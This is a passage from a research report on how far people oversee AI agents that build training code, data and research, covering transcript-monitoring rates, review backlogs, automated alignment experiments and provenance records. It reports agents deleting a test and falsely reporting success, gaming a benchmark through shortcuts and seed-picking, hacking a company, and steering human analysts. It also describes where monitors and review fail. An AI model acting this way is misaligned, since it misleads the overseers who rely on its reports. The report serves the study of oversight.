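More comments can also mean more faults. Suppose a batch of changes used to contain 10 faults, and reviewers caught and commented on 5. If AI raises the number of faults to 14 and reviewers still catch half, they write 40% more comments but miss 7 faults instead of 5. Chen and Stratton think agents submit lower-quality code. The number of bug reports stayed flat, which suggests that reviewers caught most of the additional faults, but bug reports are a crude measure. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages,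 and that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Some of the additional comments may come from automated reviewers, which 79.1% of the companies had adopted, although people still did most of the reviewing.

Some of the disagreement with GitHub may come from the methods. Bodkin and colleagues report a simple change over time. Chen and Stratton subtract the change at companies that had not yet adopted agents, so their estimate would exclude any fall in comments per line that was happening everywhere. The settings also differ, since a company can move staff from coding to review when the queue grows, while an open-source project often depends on whoever has time.

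### How far this applies to training code

The GitHub projects are the closest to this report's subject, since they come from AI developers and include published training software. But AI companies choose which code to publish, and outsiders judge them partly by it, so their internal code may get more or less review. Meta's data come from a large company with its own AI models and a strong incentive to automate, but they mostly cover software whose failures users notice. The 655 companies provide the best evidence on cause and effect but are probably the least like an AI lab.

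Code output has also grown far more at the labs than at these companies. Companies that wrote 44% more code could keep up by shifting some engineers to review, but this would be much harder with an eightfold rise like Anthropic's.

A company can't simply hire more reviewers either. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. If agents write the training infrastructure, fewer people may know that code, even as the need for such reviewers grows.

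Companies will also be under pressure to review faster. Chen and Stratton simulate the years to 2031 and find that software output rises by 57.8% if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff expects managers to respond to that difference, and notes that they can use smaller changes and better tools or let more code through unread. Approval times fall in both cases. Moving RADAR's risk threshold from the safest quarter to the safest half, for example, took a policy decision rather than any improvement in how people read.

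## Agent transcripts: how few reach a human reader

Before an agent opens a pull request, it reads files, runs commands and perhaps starts other agents. The transcript records this work, but the pull request shows very little of it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI models check the transcripts for misbehaviour, and people read a few of those the models flag. This is escalation review, and both companies have published enough figures for outsiders to estimate how much people read.

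### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

Anthropic published its figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) links them to a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's "most-used internal platform", according to a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026).

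Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them (about one in 2,000), as Pistillo and colleagues report from the company's publications. Software filters the flagged transcripts and AI models summarise them before a person sees any, so automated steps determine which ones people read. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the readers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from models that may have aims of their own.

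If each transcript takes an hour to read, 50 a week is slightly more than one full-time job. At that pace, a hundred full-time readers could read about 4,000 a week, or only 4% of the flags.

Some transcripts take far longer than an hour to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR had AI do much of the reading and spent about $400,000 on it. At the average reading speed used earlier, a person would need more than 52 hours to read one million tokens. If every transcript were that length, reading all 1,300 would take one person 38 years, and reading 50 a week would take about 66 full-time people. Most of the transcripts that reach Anthropic's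 researchers are therefore presumably much shorter, or the researchers read only parts of them.

### One transcript in a million

Anthropic does not report how many transcripts its agents produce, but Pistillo and colleagues work it out from the flags. If 100,000 flags are between 0.2% and 0.1% of all transcripts, the weekly total is between

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50 \text{ million} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100 \text{ million}$$

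Fifty transcripts out of 50 million is one in a million, or 0.0001%. Out of 100 million, it is one in two million.

This estimate combines the 50 readings from a risk report covering February to July with Anthropic's August measurements from a second document. The difference in dates hardly matters, because even if the number of readings had doubled by August, people would have read at most one transcript in 500,000.

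The share that people review depends more on what counts as one transcript. If 30,000 agents work around the clock, they put in about 5 million hours a week. Spread over 50 to 100 million transcripts, that is an average of three to six minutes each, so a typical transcript probably records a small job that one agent gave another. The 50 that people read may be much longer. If they covered five hours of work each, people would be reviewing about one agent hour in 20,000, which is 50 to 100 times the share suggested by counting transcripts.

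Pistillo and colleagues put the share of OpenAI's coding transcripts escalated for human review at 0.001% to 0.01%. IT Brief UK gives the numbers behind this range. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of transcripts from its internal coding agents, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts. Members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these cases, many of which were deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

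People review about as many cases at OpenAI as at Anthropic. OpenAI's 1,000 cases in five months come to about 46 a week, compared with Anthropic's 50. OpenAI's rate is between 10 and 200 times Anthropic's because Anthropic's total is much larger. OpenAI published its figures in March 2026. If its agents have been doing more work since then, its rate has probably fallen, unless people now review more cases.

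The share of transcripts that people read can fall even as oversight improves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August the company extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. If people keep reading 50 transcripts a week, they will read a smaller share of a larger total, even though the monitors now cover work they previously missed.

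### Engineers who watch their own agents

These rates include only transcripts read by dedicated safety staff. Engineers also see what their own agents do, and many read the resulting code. They are better placed than a safety researcher to notice that an agent has used the wrong dataset, because they know which one they wanted.

Employees also have limited time to read agents' work. By August, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but watch agents could spend ten minutes on each hour of their work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many employees now build tools that make the agents' work easier to see, or monitor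 whole chains of agents instead of reading each one's output.

People still intervene often. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Someone who answers an agent's question learns a little about what it is doing and has a chance to stop it. But an engineer with several agents waiting has a strong incentive to answer quickly, and can approve the next step without looking at the earlier ones.

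The share of transcripts that at least one person has partly read is therefore probably much higher than one in a million. It is hard to say how much higher, and the share would differ between sessions where an engineer answers questions all afternoon and sessions where agents work overnight. The estimate for Anthropic also leaves out any agents working outside its most-used platform.

### What an agent did and what it left behind

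Reading a transcript is also different from checking the code or data that the agent produced. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real coding session in which an agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent could not convert one test, so it deleted that test and reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. Anyone who read only this final report would have thought the job was complete, but the agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, so a person who read the whole transcript could have caught it.

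An honest mistake may leave no such clue. Suppose an agent reads its instructions and writes the three-line grader from earlier in the report, which gives full marks to any log whose last line contains the word "passed". It tests the grader on a successful log and gets the expected score. The agent has broken no rule and hidden nothing, so a monitor for misbehaviour would have nothing to flag. A safety researcher might read the whole transcript and find it reassuring, even though the grader would reward a model for doing nothing.

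An agent could use a password it was not supposed to have and then write flawless code. A colleague reviewing the pull request would approve it, and only the transcript would show the problem.

People reviewing training material would learn most by reading both the transcript and the code or data the agent produced. From a transcript, a reviewer can learn that the agent never tried its grader on a failed log, which isn't visible in the code, and then know exactly what to test. A single transcript may also contain the prompt that generated a million synthetic documents. But safety staff who read transcripts are looking for signs of misbehaviour, and the 50 they read each week provide little evidence of whether the agents' graders and datasets are sound.

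### Why companies read only the flagged transcripts

Sending people the most suspicious transcripts is a sensible use of their time when the goal is to find misbehaviour. Suppose agents produce 75 million transcripts a week and 750 of them contain something serious. Someone who read 50 at random each week would find a serious one about once in 38 years. Now suppose monitors flag 600 of the 750, along with 99,400 harmless transcripts. Someone who read 50 random flagged transcripts a week would find a serious one about every three weeks, and more often if a further filter moved the worst cases to the top.

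By the sampling formula, a reader would have to read about 1.5 million randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 150 serious cases that the monitors missed.

The steps that reduce 100,000 flags to 50 are much easier to check. Even if all 50 transcripts that people read were serious, 550 of the 600 serious cases flagged would be among the unread flags. A random sample of 543 unread flags would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading that sample at 50 a week would take 11 weeks. If readers found several serious cases in it, the company would know that its filters were discarding transcripts that people needed to see.

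Neither company has published a full test of its human review. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at both companies, and proposes in its report that developers also plant known flaws to measure how many the human reviewers miss. So even for the 50 transcripts that people read, outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers would notice a serious problem.

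Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would learn more by sampling the unread flags than by confirming that people read 50 transcripts a week.

### How long a flag can wait

In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Starting the review sooner would have saved very little time.

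At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week after it is created, and within a few days when the company has just started using a new model. A week's delay leaves time to correct a dataset before a training run that starts next month, but it is too long for work like OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which 10,000 agents finished in 88 hours.

Problems can go unnoticed for months when nobody flags them. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes incidents during the company's evaluations. The earliest dates from April 2026, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing the transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure of its own. Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents.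 Anthropic had the transcripts, so someone could have found the problem in April by reading the right one.

A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm the readers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people can review 50 a week:

$$\frac{5{,}000 \text{ flags}}{50 \text{ flags per week}} = 100 \text{ weeks}$$

Clearing the backlog would take almost two years, during which the agents might continue to cause harm and trigger more flags. According to the report, reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough in a severe incident. To finish in a week, they would have to work at 100 times their usual rate. At an hour per transcript, that would take 125 people working full time, and any engineers who helped might have little practice at spotting misbehaviour.

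Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, so the example's 5,000 extra flags would raise the total by only 5%. The filters might discard nearly all of them, in which case no queue would form and nobody would notice a surge. A two-year backlog would arise only if all 5,000 were serious enough to need human review. Even then, the workload would depend more on the number of causes than on the number of flags. Unrelated problems would each need separate review, but if one bad instruction had set off all the agents, a reviewer might identify it after reading 20 transcripts and stop every agent that had received it.

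A company can also pause work until someone has reviewed it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks on unreleased models. By the end of August it had added an automated check and restarted most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments remained paused until people could review them. A long review queue delays training, but the model does not learn from the paused environments in the meantime.

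## Human approval of AI research: two Anthropic experiments

Reviewers of code and transcripts look at work that agents have already done. In research, people also decide which questions to study, how to measure success and which results to believe. Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 give evidence of how much people contribute to these decisions when agents do most of the work.

Anthropic tracks the automation of its research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, with six levels from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work had reached AL5. The Chinese technology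 site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude judges assigned the levels, so the 26% is largely Claude's own estimate of how much it does.

METR, an outside assessor, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees to estimate how much AI is speeding up this work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D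 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

### Nine agents and a research problem

The first experiment, published in April, gave agents a problem from AI safety. If models become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers imitate this by using a small, weak model in place of the person. The weak "teacher" labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger "student" learns from those labels. The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

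$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The best possible score is what the student would get after training on correct labels. If that score is 80% and the teacher gets 60%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models and a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each agent could develop ideas and run experiments in its own sandbox, and it shared findings and code with the others. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap in 800 total agent hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

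The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Even so, the improvement is large, and the agents cost only $22 an hour.

People chose the problem, the models and the data, and designed the scoring. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 0.7, a little under three times as much as the researchers had. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a workflow. In its later essay on automating its own work, Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful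 role that people played.

### How the agents cheated

That description leaves out the work of catching cheating. Wen and colleagues had tried to make their data hard to game, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty. The agents found shortcuts anyway, especially on two further tasks that involved judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct.

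On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs against some tests and read off the results. Agents also worked out which programs came from the same model, and which models' programs were more often correct. They could do this because the researchers had used programs from several models to avoid favouring one model's style.

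*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the researchers detected the maths and coding hacks and disqualified the entries, but it does not explain how they noticed. A high score would not have revealed the cheating, but a description of the method might have, because anyone who knew the purpose of the experiment could see that choosing the most common answer makes no use of the teacher.

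Agents also cheated in a way that is harder to see, by trying many random seeds and keeping those that scored best. A seed is a number that determines the chance elements of a training run. A method reads the same whether or not its seed was lucky, so a reviewer would need to see the record of submissions or run the method again with new seeds. Limiting submissions did little to stop the cheating unless the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

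People could read the methods partly because most were simple. Wen and colleagues describe a few as alien, including one that keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the text. Anthropic reports that people can still interpret what the agents did and why, but warns that they may not always be able to.

### Results that did not carry over

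The researchers then tested whether the agents' ideas worked on other tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within random variation. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the method behind the headline result may never have been tested in production. They suspect the problem was how they elicited preferences from the larger model. Because the trial tested a single idea with a simple set-up, it is only weak evidence that the agents' research fails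 at scale, but it is better evidence that reviewers shouldn't approve such a method for production based on its original score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up in August, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour and compared the agents with a stronger human group, 28 people who each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. On deception, the agents' best method beat the experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. It also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally go through.

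### Analysts who followed a coin flip

In both of these studies, people could rely on a score. Many research decisions have no score because several answers are reasonable, and experts usually expect to make these decisions themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts do make them. They recruited 50 people who work professionally on causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data. Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating the benefits of a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

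The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

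Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. They chose an option about 14% of the time when the agent argued against it and 86% of the time when the agent argued for it, a difference of 72 percentage points. If the four decisions were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all four ($0.86^4 \approx 0.55$), compared with 6% by chance. The agent also increased by 53 percentage points the rate at which analysts abandoned a side they had already taken.

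The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted recommendations by 17 points, which could plausibly be chance in a sample of this size ($p = 0.069$). But the analysts' earlier choices affected the result they saw when making the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who ignored the agent's advice on the conclusion could still reach that conclusion by using the methods the agent had favoured.

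Asking the analysts would not have revealed much of this. They remembered their decisions mostly accurately, but over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who read these explanations would probably have thought an expert had considered the alternatives independently.

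Analysts who followed the agent were not necessarily careless. Both options were reasonable, and some analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing. The experiment can't distinguish them from those who just went along. It also used a fictional client and one short task, and people might resist more when their own reputation is at stake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, although an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that.

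The experiment compared analysts whose agents favoured one option with analysts whose agents favoured the other. This is a clean way to measure the agents' influence, but no group worked alone or with a neutral agent, so the experiment can't show what the analysts would have chosen by themselves. It also can't show whether people would choose a bad option because an agent favoured it, since neither option was bad.

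A separate experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues did include a neutral adviser and bad options. Its 233 participants made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some consulted an AI that secretly promoted worse options, which raised their odds of preferring one roughly five- to eightfold. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that most participants still called these advisers helpful. Choosing a fitness tracker is very different from reviewing research, but together the two studies make it hard to assume that people would notice when an agent steers them badly.

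### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Reviewers are more likely to notice a bad argument if they know the subject well, and using agents may reduce that knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when machines take over routine work, people are left to supervise and to step in when something goes wrong, but they no longer get the practice that would prepare them to do so.

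The randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin support part of this argument, since code reviewers need the reading and debugging skills that AI help impaired. But the developers were learning an unfamiliar library, so the results concern how people acquire a skill and are little evidence of whether experts lose one. If the effect lasts, companies might not notice it for years, because reviewers who learned without AI would still be there to catch faults. In a study of its own engineers, Anthropic asked how to maintain technical expertise. Claude Opus 4 was among its best models at the time, and Anthropic's agents have taken over far more of the work since then.

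Experts can also perform worse while using an automated aid, even if their skill is intact. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the computer aid. In another study, manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents' house valuations as much as students' valuations, but unlike the students, the agents mostly denied it. Herdağdelen's analysts gave similar accounts of their own decisions.

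As a simple precaution, reviewers could write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. This would at least record how often the agent changes their minds. But it would take more time, and it only works if reviewers can reach a judgement without the agent, which is difficult when the agent has done all the analysis.

### Why safety research may be especially hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that human approval could fail badly in one kind of research even if no agent ever tries to deceive anyone. The researchers, all from the UK AI Security Institute, are concerned with plans to have AI agents do the research that establishes whether the next generation of AI is safe. Their argument has five steps:

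1. Before deploying a new model, a company needs a reliable estimate of the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.
2. Producing this estimate takes judgements that have no clear criteria and on which people are systematically wrong.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make errors in these judgements, and reviewers will miss many of them.
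4. These errors will be harder to catch than those in research by people.
5. Other sciences correct such errors over time, but here a company could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

If all five are right, researchers could sincerely believe that a dangerous model was safe after extensive human review.

The second step depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. The weak-to-strong problem was crisp because a score showed whether a method worked. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is fuzzy, and experts can reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks where people's judgement is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues give examples from the history of science, including physicists' long-held belief that an invisible medium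 carried light.

Combining evidence is one of these difficult tasks. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each would have a 30% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that none of the studies would detect scheming if it is. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 10%. Each study could be sound given its assumption, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong. Agents that share the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions too. The analysts' experiment suggests that human reviewers would not restore much independence if they all worked with the same agent.

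For the fourth step, Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as giving a scheming test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They produce more research than people can read carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

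This is the least certain step because it compares AI research with human research, and there is little direct evidence on which has more undetected errors. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people caught several agents cheating, which is somewhat encouraging, but nobody knows how many cheats they missed, and the task had been chosen because it was easy to score. The production trial shows how the correction in the fifth step normally works. Researchers put an impressive result through a harder test and learned that it did not carry over. A company can't safely run the equivalent test for scheming, because it would have to give a model the opportunity to do serious harm and wait to see what happens.

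The best reply is that agents might help people solve the problem of judging fuzzy work. Anthropic suggests that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents to assess research that people can't assess reliably. People would then need to be right only about easier questions. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation one of the two leading approaches. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier parts that people can check. They object to the first because developers can't confirm that good judgement has carried over to a task nobody can grade. They object to the second because some of the parts will still require difficult judgement, and existing methods can't properly recombine parts that share assumptions.

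Researchers could test some of this now with two experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose. In the first, reviewers would judge an agent's work on a problem from finished research whose results are too recent for the agent to have learned. The known results would show whether the reviewers were right. In the second, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with agents' help. Such experiments would provide the missing comparison in the fourth step if they also included papers by people.

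### Decisions that companies keep for people

Anthropic says people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising when an approach is a dead end. OpenAI gives a similar list that also includes decisions about deployment.

Anthropic has some evidence on how long people may keep their advantage in judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The researchers' choices were easier to beat here because they were bad ones. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well,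 the models won only about 20%. A model with that record would be useful as a second opinion but a poor replacement for a good researcher, though newer models have probably improved on it.

Some of these decisions are easier to reserve for people than others. If only an executive can authorise a deployment, everyone knows who made the decision, and an agent can't make it by accident. Deciding which results to trust is much harder to reserve for people, because the person usually relies on an agent's analysis. The executive's decision depends on that analysis too. Herdağdelen's analysts all made their own final recommendations, but coin flips about the methods predicted four out of five of them.

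## Provenance records: tracing which model wrote what

Training material, like the explanations that Herdağdelen's analysts gave, rarely shows how much of it came from a model. A synthetic document or a grader looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. A provenance record lists which person or model made an item, from what inputs, and where it was used. Software can write most of the record while the work is going on.

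### A record for one synthetic dataset

If a company has a model rewrite two million web pages as questions and answers, the provenance record for that dataset starts with a content hash, a short number computed from a file's exact contents. Changing one comma produces a different hash, so engineers can check that they have the recorded dataset and not an edited copy with the same name. Hashing each document separately also lets them look up a single page. At 32 bytes per hash, the 2.44 billion documents in the Indic corpus would need about 78 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

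The next entry identifies the generating model. A company may have dozens of saved versions of one model, so the record should include a hash of the weights as well as the model's name. If the model runs on another company's servers, the developer can record only the name and date and has to trust that the provider didn't change anything. The exact version also matters because subliminal learning seems to require a teacher and student with the same starting weights.

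The record then includes the full prompt, where the team whose synthetic responses were all about tacos could have found the cause. Next, it lists the seeds as hashes of the original web pages. If a seed is itself synthetic, as many were in the Indic corpus, its hash leads to another record, so tracing the document back to human text requires at least two records.

For each filter, the record needs the version of the classifier or judge, the pass mark, and the number of documents rejected. For human checks, it needs the readers' names, the documents they read, how they chose those documents, and what they found. An entry such as "299 random documents, two faulty" lets later readers estimate the fault rate, while "reviewed and approved" is almost useless to them.

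A dataset's record may be finished before any training run uses the dataset, so it may not list those runs. The simplest solution is for each run to save the hashes of everything it trains on. Software can then search those lists for a document's hash to find the runs that used it.

### A record for a code change

A record for a code change has similar entries. Git computes a hash for each change and stores an author, but the author is often the engineer whose account submitted the change, even if an agent wrote every line. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, only 17% of recent pull requests had detectable traces of AI use. A useful record lists the engineer who asked for the change, the model version that wrote it, and the agent session, with a link to the transcript.

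The reviewer's entry should record whether a person or a model approved the change, and include the hash of the approved version, because authors sometimes edit the change after approval. The last entry records the build, when software packages the code into the program that runs. Without this entry, engineers might know which grader is in the codebase today but not which one scored a model's attempts in March.

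Software engineers developed standards for such records to stop attackers from tampering with code on its way from programmer to user. Under in-toto, an open framework, each step produces a signed statement with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The project's owner specifies which steps must happen and who may perform them. A verifier then checks the signatures and confirms that each step's inputs match the previous step's outputs.

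SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far people can trust a build record. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3, the service also isolates each build so that the code being built can't forge the record. This last requirement is especially relevant to AI agents because an agent that writes its own provenance record could leave out a step, by mistake or on purpose. The system that runs the agent should therefore write the record and sign it with a key the agent can't reach.

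Developers have begun to extend these methods to AI models. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing a model's files. Users can confirm that they have the weights the developer signed, but they learn nothing about the training data. Atlas, a 2025 prototype from researchers at Intel, collects signed records throughout the training pipeline and uses protected hardware to make them harder to forge. Training records are still harder to check than build records. Someone who doubts a build record can often repeat the build and compare hashes, but repeating a large training run would cost far too much.

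### Recalling a faulty generator

Suppose engineers discover in June that version 3 of a generator model, G, often claims to have checked calculations when it hasn't. The company's records contain these events:

| Month | Event | Recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| January | G version 3 writes datasets A and B | Web pages |
| February | G version 4 writes dataset C | Web pages |
| March | The company trains model M | Dataset A and human text |
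| April | Model M writes dataset D | Web pages |
| May | The company trains model P | Datasets C and D |

A search for version 3 finds datasets A and B. No training run has used B, so the company can delete it with little loss. Model M trained on A, M then wrote dataset D, and model P trained on D. The possibly affected items are therefore datasets A, B and D and models M and P. P did not train on anything version 3 wrote, so engineers who checked only P's direct inputs would have no reason to suspect it.

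The engineers should also trace the habit back to its source. If version 3 picked it up from its training data, version 4 may have learned it from the same data, and they would add dataset C to the list.

An item on the list may still be fine, because M may not have learned the habit or D may contain no calculations. The engineers would test both models, read samples of the datasets, then decide whether to retrain. They could run the same kind of search on code to find graders that version 3 wrote and the training runs that used them.

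Without records, the company has to guess. File names might include "G" but not the version, so the company would have to suspect C too. People might remember that M trained on "the January data" but not whether that meant A, B or both, and perhaps nobody remembers which model wrote D. The company could treat everything made since January as suspect, which would be expensive, or check only what people remember and probably miss P. Software that recognises G's writing style would help a little, but versions 3 and 4 may write almost identically, and D is in M's style.

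Incomplete records are a problem too. Four links connect version 3 to P: from the generator to A, from A to M, from M to D, and from D to P. If each link has a 90% chance of being in the records, independently of the others, the chance that all four are there is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

so the search would miss about a third of chains this long. Real chains can be longer, like the series of earlier models whose transcripts shaped Claude Mythos Preview.

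### Microsoft's claim about pretraining data

One way to simplify the records is to keep synthetic text out of pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on the model whose software environments appeared earlier, says that Microsoft chose not to use any synthetic data from language models in pretraining and made "an effort to avoid and remove" AI-generated content in the material it collected. Microsoft is in a good position to know what it chose to use, but nobody can know completely which text on the web is AI-generated.

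The report documents the sources in broad categories. Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, PDFs, books and journals, and public code from GitHub. Each source had a cut-off date between June 2025 and March 2026. Microsoft used no open-source training datasets and excluded sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share them, which removed one obvious way for other companies' synthetic text to enter the corpus. Language models helped to clean some pages but could only keep or remove existing text. A later stage focused on science, mathematics and code and used a subset of the same corpus.

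Microsoft AI withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders can't trace individual documents. They also couldn't tell from the published totals which documents the model saw, because the run used web text 0.55 times on average and so left a large part of the available text unused.

Microsoft scored web pages with its own model for detecting AI-written text, and manually inspected websites to identify those with a lot of AI-generated content, which it then removed. This way, people could judge whole websites without reading billions of pages. But a few AI-written articles on a mostly human site would probably survive, and the description of the method gives no error rate for the detector. The general English web collection had about 7.4 billion documents after quality filtering, so if 1% were undetected AI text, that would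 be 74 million documents.

Code is a bigger gap, since it made up almost 55% of the training mix. The filters described for GitHub identify generated code by file path, such as files that a standard tool produces from a template. They would not catch a function an engineer copied from a chatbot. The code goes up to June 2025, when coding agents were already available, so the corpus almost certainly contains some of their work. Microsoft's claim is therefore credible if it means that the company did not add synthetic text on purpose, but "no synthetic data" would be too strong a description of the corpus.

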